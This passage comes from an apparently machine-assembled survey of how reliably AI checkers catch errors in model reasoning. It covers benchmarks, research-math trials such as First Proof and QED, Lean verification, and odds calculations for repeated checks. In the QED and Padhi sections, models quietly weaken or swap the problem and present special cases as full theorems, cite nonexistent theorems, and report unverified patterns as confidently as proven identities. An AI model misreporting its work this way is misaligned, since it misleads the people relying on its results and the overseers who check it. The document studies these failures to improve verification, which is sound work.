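These figures don't give a false acceptance rate. The programmer could revise a program after a failed test, so the final submissions exclude the faulty versions that the tester rejected. If the tester rejected 54 faulty versions and approved six, it approved 10% of them, but if it rejected only six, it approved half. To measure the rate, someone would have to save every version submitted for testing and run the independent checks on each.

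### Wrong facts and wrong sums

A task can look hard for a checker because of the kinds of error common in it. LSR-Ben's annotators also classified each error, which allows a direct comparison between kinds of error. The table gives the average share of errors missed by the best four trained detectors and the best four general models. An error counts as missed if the checker passed the step that contains it, even if it flagged a later step.

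| Kind of error | Trained detectors | General models |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief about the subject or the world | 67.2% | 28.9% |
| A contradiction of facts in the question | 51.2% | 22.1% |
| A miscalculation | 54.7% | 36.3% |
| A conclusion that doesn't follow | 50.5% | 25.1% |

Trained detectors were worst at detecting false factual claims, as might be expected of models with at most 72 billion parameters trained mostly on mathematics. Checking against a source document or using a larger model is more likely to catch these errors than adding another detector of the same kind.

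General models were worst at noticing miscalculations. GPT-5.5 missed 43.2% of them but only 15.5% of the false beliefs. In this comparison, the models had to answer without long reasoning, which may have hurt them most on arithmetic. A short program can check most calculations, so there is little reason to leave them to a language model.

### Missing steps

An error of omission leaves no faulty statement for a checker to find. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared omissions with two other kinds of error in explanations of moral judgements. Each explanation discussed an image with a short text and concluded that the behaviour shown was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers started with explanations that two annotators had found free of errors, then removed an important premise, introduced a contradiction, or added an invented detail.

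Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with an omission. They reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the apparent detections were probably guesses.

Six vision-language models did the same task. Depending on the model, they caught 70–94% of the contradictions, 50–88% of the invented details and 30–68% of the omissions. In a smaller test of repeated checking, with five calls per explanation, the checker caught omissions in 28.4% of calls. Together, the five calls caught only 42% of the omissions, compared with the roughly 81% expected if the calls had been independent. A sixth call would probably have missed most of the rest.

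Changing the instructions made a much larger difference. Park and colleagues compared a general request to find errors, a prompt listing the kinds of error, and a question specifically about omissions. The last column is calculated for a batch in which half the explanations are sound and half have an omission.

| Instruction | Omissions caught | Sound explanations flagged | Accepted explanations that are sound |
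|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors | 31% | 20% | 54% |
| Find errors of the listed kinds | 79% | 20% | 79% |
| Find omissions | 90% | 50% | 83% |

Listing the kinds of error did not increase false alarms, so it is an easy improvement to any adversarial check. Asking only about omissions makes the accepted explanations slightly more reliable, but the checker then rejects half of the sound explanations. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the rejections and a missed gap would have serious consequences.

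Confident wording also made human readers less likely to report an error. They reported one in 47.0% of explanations with neutral wording and 40.5% of those with confident phrases such as "without doubt". Readers who missed an error trusted the model about as much as those who had read a sound explanation.

Omissions are especially hard to classify as errors in moral judgements, because people often leave out premises that everyone accepts. A reader may notice a gap without considering it an error. Mathematics has stricter rules, and Hard2Verify's annotators marked unsupported steps as wrong. But a checker still has to decide how much detail a proof needs, and experts may disagree.

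### Finding the first wrong step

Checkers are worse at locating the first error than at judging steps one by one. Chi and Wang measured both on 100 logic problems with solutions of seven to ten steps. To make each solution, a program took a correct chain of reasoning, inserted an error at a chosen step, and recalculated everything after it. The later steps followed from the error, much as step 3 of the seating solution correctly subtracts the wrong number. For most kinds of error, a prover confirmed that the altered step didn't follow from the earlier ones.

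Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error in 82.5% of solutions. GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5% on the same two measures, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.8% and 33.3%. Chi and Wang conclude that locating the first error takes more than the ability to classify steps.

Much of the gap may arise because locating an error takes several correct judgements in a row. To locate an error at step 5, a checker has to accept four correct steps and then reject the wrong one. If each judgement has a 94.1% chance of being right, and the chances are independent, all five are right 74% of the time. At GPT-5's 86.6%, the figure is 49%. Both models located errors more often than this calculation predicts. It assumes that Chi and Wang scored classification step by step, which seems likely, and that a typical error is near the middle of the solution. If both assumptions hold, the results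 don't show that locating errors is a separate skill.

In Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored 89.5 on judging whether a whole solution was correct and 69.7 on locating its first error, so its verdict is more reliable than its location of the error. This gap matters when a flag is used to repair a solution, because a generator that receives a flag on the wrong step may change something that was right and leave the real error in place.

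### When every equation is true

Some solutions are wrong even though every equation in them is correct. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, studied the answers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, to 1,319 school word problems. The model solved only 27.8% of them. In 67.1% of its failures, the solution contained no false equation. In these cases, the model had usually misread the question or chosen the wrong calculation and then carried it out correctly.

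In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true, and together they use every number in the question.

Hegde first trained a detector to look for signs of error within a solution, such as false equations, unused numbers and steps that use numbers with no source. It was fairly good at finding miscalculations, but it flagged solutions with a wrong plan less often than correct solutions (12% compared with 18.3%).

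The alternative is to change one quantity in the question and see whether the model still follows the method it wrote down. A program turns the solution into a formula by replacing its numbers with variables. It then changes one number in the question, say the price from $2 to $5, and calculates the formula's new result. For the eggs, this is 5 × 41 = 205. The same model then answers the altered question from scratch. It answered 450, which doesn't match, so the test rejected the original solution. The test doesn't require the correct answer to the altered question, which is 45.

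The test was possible for 847 of the solutions, of which 268 were correct:

| | Test accepts | Test rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 146 | 122 | 268 |
| Wrong solutions | 95 | 484 | 579 |
| All solutions | 241 | 606 | 847 |

The test accepted 16.4% of the incorrect solutions and rejected 45.5% of the correct ones. Of the solutions it accepted, 60.6% were correct, compared with 31.6% of all solutions before the test, a verifier gain of 29 points. It rejected 81.4% of the solutions with a wrong plan or a misread question, most of which the detector had missed.

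The many false rejections occur largely because the model is weak. Even when a solution is right and its formula correctly predicts the answer to the altered question, the model often gets that question wrong, and the mismatch leads to a rejection. Acceptances are therefore more reliable than rejections. A stronger model should produce fewer false rejections, but Hegde didn't test one.

A stronger model might also make its mistakes more consistently, and the test can't detect a mistake that the model repeats. In the seating problem with seven people instead of six, the faulty method gives 6! − 5! = 600, while the correct answer is 6! − 2 × 5! = 480. If the model again leaves out the factor of 2 for the two neighbours swapping places, it also answers 600, and the test accepts the faulty solution. Blind re-derivation has the same weakness, although changing a number gives the model one more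 chance to use a different method.

The method also needs a number that can be changed safely. Hegde's program found one in 71.0% of the questions. It required that the solution use the number, and it avoided changes that would lead to fractions or negative results where the original had none. The method doesn't apply to proofs.

Finding such errors is easier than fixing them. Suppose a system replaces every flagged answer with a second attempt, which repairs a share *R* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *D* of the correct ones. The replacement raises accuracy only if the share of flagged answers that are really wrong is greater than

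*D* / (*R* + *D*)

In Hegde's experiment, the second attempt repaired 12.3% of the wrong answers that the detector had flagged and spoiled 74.6% of the correct ones, so retrying would repair more answers than it spoiled only if more than 85.9% of the flags were right. In fact, 87.6% were right. Out of 540 second attempts, 58 repaired an answer and 50 spoiled one, a net gain of eight. At most about 16% of the model's failures had any correct steps before the first false equation, so the second attempt rarely had correct work to build on. For a system like this, it is better to withhold a flagged answer or pass it to a stronger model than to ask the same model again.

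### Evidence by task

The table lists the main result for each task and the weakness that most limits its use elsewhere.

| Task | Error type | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, mostly with a single answer | First wrong step | Best F1 of 84.4 on ProcessBench, by Gemini 3.8 Flash | A checker may know the answer without following the steps |
| Olympiad problems | Wrong or unsupported steps | GPT-5 scored 85.8 on steps and 69.7 on the first error | Models from 2025, partly marking their own work |
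| Science and logic | First wrong step | Best average F1 of 64.4, by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Annotators disagreed on about a fifth of the labels |
| Short clinical texts | Broken rule of reasoning | 98.0% on causal attribution for one model, 60.0–81.6% for three others | Template items, and accuracies identical to the solver's |
| Engineering programs | Natural bugs | The tester approved six wrong programs out of 85 | No count of the faulty versions it stopped |
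| Moral judgements about images | Missing premise | People caught 39.4% and models 30–68% | Inserted errors, some of which readers may not consider errors |
| Computer-generated logic problems | Location of the first error | Gemini 3.1 located 82.5% and classified 94.1% of steps correctly | Only 100 solutions, and locating an error requires several correct judgements |
| School word problems | Wrong plan or misread question | The altered-quantity test rejected 81.4% | One old, weak model |

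## Checking research mathematics without an answer key

A benchmark can score a checker only if someone already knows where the errors are. Hard2Verify and DeepSeekMath-V2 relied on experts' marks for competition problems, but a new theorem has no official solution. Either specialists have to read the proposed proof, which often takes half a year or more, or someone has to translate it into a form a program can check.

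### First Proof

First Proof is a series of trials in which mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own research. Eleven mathematicians set the first ten problems on 5 February 2026. The problems were lemmas, the minor theorems that lead to a larger result. The mathematicians kept their solutions unpublished until 14 February, so the people running the models had no answer key before then.

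In the organizers' own tests, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Only two of the proofs were correct, and one of those was nearly identical to an existing proof.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems and described the process in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Staff arranged a back-and-forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. After experts commented on some drafts, staff asked the model to expand or clarify them. For some problems, staff used their own judgement to pick the best of several attempts.

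OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the experts' feedback to list six attempts, on problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, as having a high chance of being correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. By 20 February, the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had convinced the company that its attempt on problem 2 was wrong.

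OpenAI does not report ChatGPT's verdict on problem 2, so this should not be counted as a false acceptance by ChatGPT, which may have objected to the proof or only tidied its wording. Still, a process that included both a second model and expert readers ended in a wrong belief. OpenAI acknowledges that its process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

A later round in 2026 had stricter rules and paid expert graders, who met at Harvard for two days. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to patch. By that standard, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of ten new problems, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model, which could consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it was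 stuck.

The council may have helped, but a difference of about two problems out of ten is small, and other parts of the system may explain it. The council also took part in the search for proofs, so the score doesn't measure how well it checks them. We also can't tell from the score whether the council approved the three or four failed attempts.

### Separate calls to one model

More is documented about the checking in QED, an open-source system that tries to prove research-level statements without human help. In the earliest version, the same model wrote the proofs and checked them in separate calls. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *QED* that the checker couldn't see the prover's conversation but still often missed subtle flaws. They give no error rates for that version. They attribute the missed flaws to the checker sharing the prover's habits of reasoning, an explanation that fits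 what Jin and colleagues measured on medical images.

In the redesigned system, the checker receives only the original problem and the finished proof. One stage examines the proof's structure, including its citations and whether it is complete. A second stage goes through the reasoning step by step. An and colleagues separated the two stages because a single call that checked everything tended to miss critical problems.

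Several of the checks target faults that a reader of the proof alone could easily overlook:

- Models sometimes changed the problem. They added an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved a special case and presented it as the whole theorem. The checker now compares the statement word by word with the original.
- Models cited theorems that did not exist or that said something else. Without a dedicated check, a high percentage of the citations from Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 had faults of this kind.
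- Models wrote "clearly" at the hardest step and proved the easy ones at length. The prover now has to mark the key original steps, and the checker enforces this.

Seven experts supplied 18 research projects for which they knew of no complete solution, and QED solved five. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and checker, the system produced 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. The experts agreed with all 17 acceptances.

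An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, dividing by the number of accepted proofs. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 16% of the proofs that this checker accepts were wrong, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting 17 out of 17 right. The 17 proofs may also be weaker evidence than 17 independent ones, because only five projects ended in a solution and several candidates probably proved the same result. The count also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct, so a checker could have the same record by accepting only the clearest proofs.

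The same model wrote and checked the proofs in this test, as in the version that failed. This suggests that the checker's instructions and the input it received mattered more than a change of model would have. But An and colleagues did not run the old and new checkers on the same proofs, so the improvement could have other causes, such as better models.

### The questions that exposed errors

People can also find errors in proofs they aren't qualified to judge, if they ask for the right comparison. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes two months of work with Claude on problems about counting and arranging things, posed by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators. Claude supplied the ideas, the proofs and all the code. Padhi, who had taken one university course in multivariable calculus, chose the problems,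 ran the computations and looked for errors.

Three questions proved most productive:

1. Against what independently known quantity has this been checked?
2. What would the output look like if it were wrong?
3. How long will this computation take?

The first question matters because a long argument can be internally consistent and still be wrong. In one case Claude had built a chain of five reductions, each checked against the one before, so an early error could have passed through all of them. A 20-line script compared the final result with five values established by other means and two more that the chain had never used, and all seven matched.

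Asking for a known value also exposed a sign error. Padhi's rule was to try any new tool on a solved problem first, and one tool's answer was off by exactly twice a known term, as one would expect when a calculation subtracts a term it should add. The error had already corrupted two days of output.

To answer the second question, Padhi and Claude ran versions of a calculation that ought to fail. To test whether one component of a formula affected the results, they removed it and compared the reduced formula's results with the correct values. The reduced formula gave wrong results in exactly the cases where the component should have mattered. If it had still matched everywhere, the full formula's agreement with the correct values would have been no evidence that the component was right.

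The third question mostly saved time. Claude often proposed computations without estimating how long they would take, so Padhi timed a small case, extrapolated, and abandoned several computations as a result.

Claude also reported with equal confidence identities it had verified exactly and patterns that had held for five values. One of those patterns failed at the sixth value.

Padhi used re-derivation to check a result about Chomp, a game in which two players take turns biting pieces out of a grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner square loses. The claim was that a 10 by 42 grid has exactly three winning first moves. Two computations that represented the positions differently gave the same answer, and a separately written program confirmed it. Claude wrote all the code, so the programs could still have shared a misunderstanding of the rules. A known case helps guard against this. Mathematicians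 already knew that the 8 by 10 grid has two winning first moves, so a program with the wrong rules would probably fail on it.

These checks are better at testing formulas and programs than proofs. A formula can match every known value even if the argument for it has a gap. Padhi is also describing their own project, and the account includes only the errors that were found. Padhi judges that Claude, working unsupervised, would have produced a confident and substantially incorrect document.

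### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, organized into 372 groups of related results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

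OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which relies on the website Retraction Watch, a sign error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others used. The company also revised 14 manuscripts. The changes included repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and updating an outdated citation.

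The spread of the error shows the weakness of checking papers one at a time. A checker that assumes an earlier construction is correct can follow every step of the two later papers and find nothing wrong. But all three papers depend on one calculation, so the later two are no more reliable than the first. To catch this, a reviewer needs a list of what each result relies on, and when one paper is corrected, every paper that uses it needs to be checked again.

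Accounts differ on who found the error. OpenAI says its own internal audit did, according to Fakti.bg, which also draws on Retraction Watch. Another Infobae article, citing *Scientific American*, attributes the discovery to experts. If the audit found the error, OpenAI had a check that worked but ran it too late; otherwise, its checks missed an error that outside mathematicians caught.

The reports don't describe how the company checked the manuscripts in either case, so we can't calculate a checker's error rate from them. Three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn after one day, but we can't infer much from that about how many of the others are wrong, because nobody has reported how many were checked thoroughly.

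Most of the results had no formal proof that a computer could check. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results are formalized, according to the repository, while Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* gives a figure of 300 formalized results. According to Fakti.bg, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. These figures may not measure the same thing. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors.

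Mathematicians have only begun to review the rest. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee recounts asking a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about a high-profile result. It called the result "a serious hallucination" and advised a complete expert audit. Without an answer key, it is unclear whether the model correctly rejected the result or invented an objection, as adversarial checkers often do. The words Lee quotes don't identify a faulty step, so they give a mathematician nothing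 specific to test.

### What a proof kernel checks

OpenAI formalized its proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean's proof kernel, the small program that checks each step against fixed rules, would normally reject a step with the wrong sign.

Translating a proof into Lean takes extra work, but models now do much of it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalize and verify it.

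The kernel can't tell whether the formal theorem says what the mathematician meant. If someone formalized the seating problem with the six people in a row, the kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong answer, 480. A reviewer therefore has to make three checks beyond running the kernel:

| Possible fault | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement differs from the intended one | Someone who understands the problem reads the statement and its definitions |
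| The author left a step unproved | Software searches for the placeholders that Lean allows in unfinished proofs |
| The author assumed something that needed proof | Software lists the axioms on which the theorem depends |

Only the first requires mathematical judgement. The danger is greatest when one model writes both the statement and the proof, because it can make the same mistake in both or replace a hard problem with an easier one, as the models in QED did. It is safer for a person to settle the formal statement before anyone writes the proof. Comparing formal versions written in two differently structured languages, as Dai and colleagues did for programs, can also reveal a misreading.

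### The Riemann Hypothesis

This procedure was tested on a much larger proof in November 2026. The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that the zeta function equals zero only at points that are either negative even integers or complex numbers with real part ½. The positions of these points determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no proof written for human readers. He acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

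A day later, two organizations that develop Lean and its main library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint announcement, in which they express full confidence in the result.

A proof like this could most easily mislead through its formal statement. The simplest formula for the zeta function is an infinite sum that works only for numbers with real part greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. A formal version of the hypothesis restricted to that region would be true and fairly easy to prove. The kernel would accept the proof, but the original hypothesis would remain unproved.

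Alpöge and Claude could use an existing formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the announcement, as part of their work on Mathlib. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib. This rules out a statement adjusted to suit the proof, though people can also make mistakes when they formalize a problem.

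One reviewer tested for such a mistake by using the theorem to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If the formal statement had been too weak, these proofs would probably have failed. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the same reviewer compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and did not assume the hypothesis itself.

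The remaining worry was that a bug in Lean's kernel could make it accept a faulty proof. Lean has had bugs before. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that developers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The reviewer ran three of these versions. One took about 28 minutes and another took just over three minutes. The third stopped on five files because it reached a limit on computation steps, and accepted them once the reviewer raised the limit.

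Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can fail on the same input, which is a reason for some caution. Kernels also implement the same logical rules, so a flaw in the rules would affect them all. The Lean and Mathlib organizations addressed this by including two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, with formal proofs that neither can accept an incorrect proof. They also ran checks on an export of the finished proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

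These checks give much stronger support than another language model's approval would, because each possible failure has its own test and anyone with the files can rerun the tests. They certify that the theorem is true but don't explain why. In early December 2026, IBTimes Australia reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize for the problem. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, noted that nobody yet fully understood the proof.

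## How much an acceptance is worth

Most answers get a verdict from a fallible checker rather than a machine-checked proof, so the user has to decide how much an acceptance raises the chance that the answer is right. This depends on how often the generator is right, how often the checker accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

### One acceptance

Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers and 800 are correct. The checker passes 90% of the correct answers (720) and 30% of the wrong ones (60). Of the 780 accepted answers, 720 (92.3%) are correct.

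The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is correct are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. The checker passes correct answers three times as often as wrong ones, so an acceptance triples the odds to 12 to 1, which is again 92.3%. With *c* for the share of correct answers passed and *w* for the share of wrong answers passed,

odds after an acceptance = odds before × *c*/*w*

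This is Bayes' rule. Aksu (2026) builds a theory of reliable problem-solving on it in *Odds Law* and points out that a single check cannot multiply the odds by more than *c*/*w*, no matter how the generator produced the answer.

The starting odds matter as much as the checker. On hard questions that the generator gets right only 10% of the time, the odds that an answer is correct start at 1 to 9. An acceptance by the same checker raises them to 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. This assumes that the checker's rates stay the same on hard questions. They may not, so it is safer to measure them on the kind of question being checked.

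A rejection multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *w*), which is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. A rejected answer from the generator that is right 80% of the time still has a 36% chance of being correct, compared with 1.6% for the generator that is right 10% of the time.

In a blind re-derivation, the checker accepts an answer when its own result matches, so *w* is the share of wrong answers that it reproduces. The vision models that Jin and colleagues tested repeated their own errors 75.7% of the time. Even if they had reproduced every correct answer, a match would have multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only 1/0.757, or 1.32, which would raise an 80% chance to 84%.

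### Several acceptances

If the checks are conditionally independent, each acceptance triples the odds again. Two acceptances give 36 to 1 (97.3%) and three give 108 to 1 (99.1%).

Now suppose that 20% of the wrong answers contain an error this checker never catches, and that it passes the other 80% only 12.5% of the time. It still passes 30% of wrong answers overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so the first acceptance is worth as much as before, but later acceptances are worth less.

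| Acceptances | Correct answers left | Wrong answers left, independent checks | Chance of being correct | Wrong answers left, shared errors | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 80.0% | 200 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 720 | 60 | 92.3% | 60 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 648 | 18 | 97.3% | 42.5 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 583 | 5.4 | 99.1% | 40.3 | 93.5% |
| 10 | 279 | 0.001 | over 99.9% | 40.0 | 87.5% |

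With shared errors, the first check removes most of the errors that this checker can catch. Of the 60 wrong answers left, 40 will pass every time. By the third check, the remaining wrong answers pass 95% of the time and the correct ones only 90%, so another acceptance slightly lowers the chance that the answer is right. After ten checks, the checker has rejected almost two thirds of the correct answers, and the answers it still accepts are less likely to be correct than those accepted after a single check.

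The general form comes from Han's model, in which each wrong answer has its own chance *w* of passing one check. If repeated checks of an answer are otherwise unrelated, it passes *k* of them with probability *w*ᵏ. Averaging over all the wrong answers gives the share that survives *k* checks, written E[*w*ᵏ]. The same reasoning gives E[*c*ᵏ] for the correct answers, so

odds after *k* acceptances = odds before × E[*c*ᵏ] / E[*w*ᵏ]

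If every wrong answer has the same *w*, then E[*w*ᵏ] is the average rate to the *k*-th power, and the formula reduces to the one for independent checks. If *w* varies, E[*w*ᵏ] is larger than that for every *k* above 1, because raising *w* to a higher power gives more weight to the answers most likely to pass. In the example, E[*w*²] is 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.125², or 0.2125, whereas independent checks would give 0.3², or 0.09.

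The errors that always pass also limit how much an acceptance can be worth. Even if the checker accepted every correct answer and caught every other error, 40 of the 840 accepted answers would be wrong, so the chance that an accepted answer is correct could not exceed 95.2%. Aksu derives a related limit: however many checks use the same evidence, together they can't do better than the best decision that evidence allows. Another check is therefore most useful when it adds new evidence, such as a program's output or a source document.

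Han's examples show how misleading the independent formula can be. In one, half the answers are correct, the checker passes 30% of wrong answers on average, and *w* varies moderately. After five acceptances, the independent formula gives a 0.2% chance of error, but the true figure is 4.7%. In another, the checker's pass rate for correct answers also varies, averaging 67%. Reliability peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty. Han chose these values for illustration and tested the method only on synthetic data, so the examples don't show how strongly real checkers' errors are correlated.

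Shared errors also change the meaning of a split verdict. If the checker accepts an answer once and rejects it once, the answer has a 63% chance of being correct if the two checks err independently. With the shared errors above, the chance is 80%, the same as before any checking, because the rejection rules out an undetectable error.

### Weighting many weak checkers

When the checkers are different models, each has its own *c* and *w*, and the better ones should count for more. Estimating these rates normally takes many labelled answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, which estimates the rates mainly from how often the checkers agree.

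In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and a pool of 33 open reward models and language-model judges scored them. Weaver rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and turns each into an acceptance or a rejection, using thresholds set on a small labelled sample. It drops checkers whose acceptance rates are implausible given how often the generator is right. It then estimates the remaining checkers' rates, calculates the probability that each answer is correct, and picks the answer with the highest probability.

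Suppose *p* is the share of answers that are correct, which Weaver estimates from the labelled sample. If two checkers are conditionally independent, then

P(first accepts) = *pc*₁ + (1 − *p*)*w*₁

P(both accept) = *pc*₁*c*₂ + (1 − *p*)*w*₁*w*₂

Anyone can count the acceptances on the left without knowing which answers are correct. Three checkers give six such equations for six unknown rates, and Weaver searches for the rates that fit best. For example, if half the answers are correct and two checkers each pass 90% of the correct and 30% of the wrong ones, each accepts 60% of all answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept the same answer 36% of the time, but they do so 45% of the time. The extra 9 points come from both checkers responding to correctness, so more agreement implies better checkers. The equations can't distinguish good checkers from consistently wrong ones,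 so the method must also assume that most checkers are better than chance.

The equations' weak point is that they assume the checkers' errors are conditionally independent. If the checkers share errors as in the earlier example, both accept 51% of the answers, and the equations count all the extra agreement as accuracy. For three such checkers, the equations give a false acceptance rate of 21% when the real rate is 30%. After three acceptances, the estimated chance that an answer is correct is 99%, but the real chance is 78%.

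Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that gains shrink as they add checkers, and attribute this to correlated biases on hard questions. They also report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between the checkers' scores. That figure covers right and wrong answers together, so it doesn't show whether the checkers accept the same wrong answers.

The project's web page, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen's *Weaver*, gives a more direct measure for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 20 of the more than 30 checkers agreed on the best answer, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they split evenly.

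Weaver needs few labels, but it is unclear how few. In one comparison in the paper, average accuracy is 84.5% with 1% of the data labeled and 87.5% with 5%, but in another it is 87.5% with 1%. The researchers also left out reward models that did no better than random selection on the benchmarks' training questions, and identifying those models takes labels too.

### Measuring the rates

The safest way to find out what an acceptance is worth is to measure it on the generator's own work:

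1. Collect answers that the generator gave to real questions, including the errors it made by itself.
2. Have something outside the models establish which answers are correct. This can be a program, a source document or experts who don't see the checkers' verdicts.
3. Run every check on every answer. Count how many wrong answers pass each check and how many pass all of them, and do the same for the correct answers.
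4. Sort the wrong answers by type of error and calculate the false acceptance rate for each type.
5. Once the check is in use, have experts review a random sample of accepted answers without telling them what any model decided.

The joint count in step 3 removes the need to assume that the checkers' errors are independent. Suppose two checkers each pass 60 of 200 wrong answers. If their errors were independent, about 18 wrong answers would pass both. If 42 pass both, and 81% of correct answers do too, two acceptances multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 0.81/0.21, or about 3.9. Assuming independence would give 9.

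Han shows that when the same model checks each wrong answer repeatedly, two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate how strongly the verdicts are correlated. Finding the share of errors that always pass takes many more verdicts per answer. In a simulation with five verdicts per answer, errors that passed every time looked almost the same as errors that passed 97% of the time. The difference was clear with 50 verdicts.

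A checker's average false acceptance rate applies only to one mix of errors. If a checker accepts 10% of miscalculations and 70% of misreadings of the question, its false acceptance rate is 40% when the two are equally common. If a new version of the generator makes four misreadings for every miscalculation, the rate rises to 58%, although the checker hasn't changed.

For the blind review in step 5, a simple rule gives the sample size. If a share *r* of accepted answers is wrong, a random sample of *n* contains no wrong ones with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *r* that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

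*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If reviewers find no wrong answers in a sample of 100, the bound is about 3%. It is 9.5% for none in 30 and 1% for none in 300. One wrong answer in 100 raises the bound to 4.7%. These bounds assume that the reviewers find every error and that the sampled answers are unrelated, so ten claims from one answer are weaker evidence than ten claims from separate answers.

A sample of accepted answers measures the share of them that are wrong, often called the miss rate, and not the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. If the generator is right 98% of the time and the checker accepts everything, a sample of 100 accepted answers has a 13% chance of containing no errors. To bound the false acceptance rate at 3%, we would need to see the checker reject all of 100 wrong answers. A generator that is wrong 5% of the time produces that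 many in about 2,000 answers.

### A worked case from cardiology

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid followed much of this procedure in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026). GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines without access to the text. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and compared each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages. The researchers did this three times, each time with four ways of searching the guidelines, and audited all 606 claims that the checker flagged on its first pass.

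Only 284 of the flagged claims (46.9%) were real errors. Of the rest, 235 agreed with the guideline and 87 followed another source or a different version of the guideline.

A second judge then examined the same claims with the same passages. It upheld 234 of the 284 flags on real errors, but also 149 of the 322 mistaken flags, almost half. A flag the judge upheld was therefore a real error 61.1% of the time, and the judge's agreement multiplied the odds that a flag was correct by only 1.8.

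This judge was GPT-5.4, the model that had written the answers, so it may well have been wrong about the same facts as the generator and relied on the same evidence as the first checker. Masimov and colleagues nevertheless describe it as independent of the failure modes they were evaluating.

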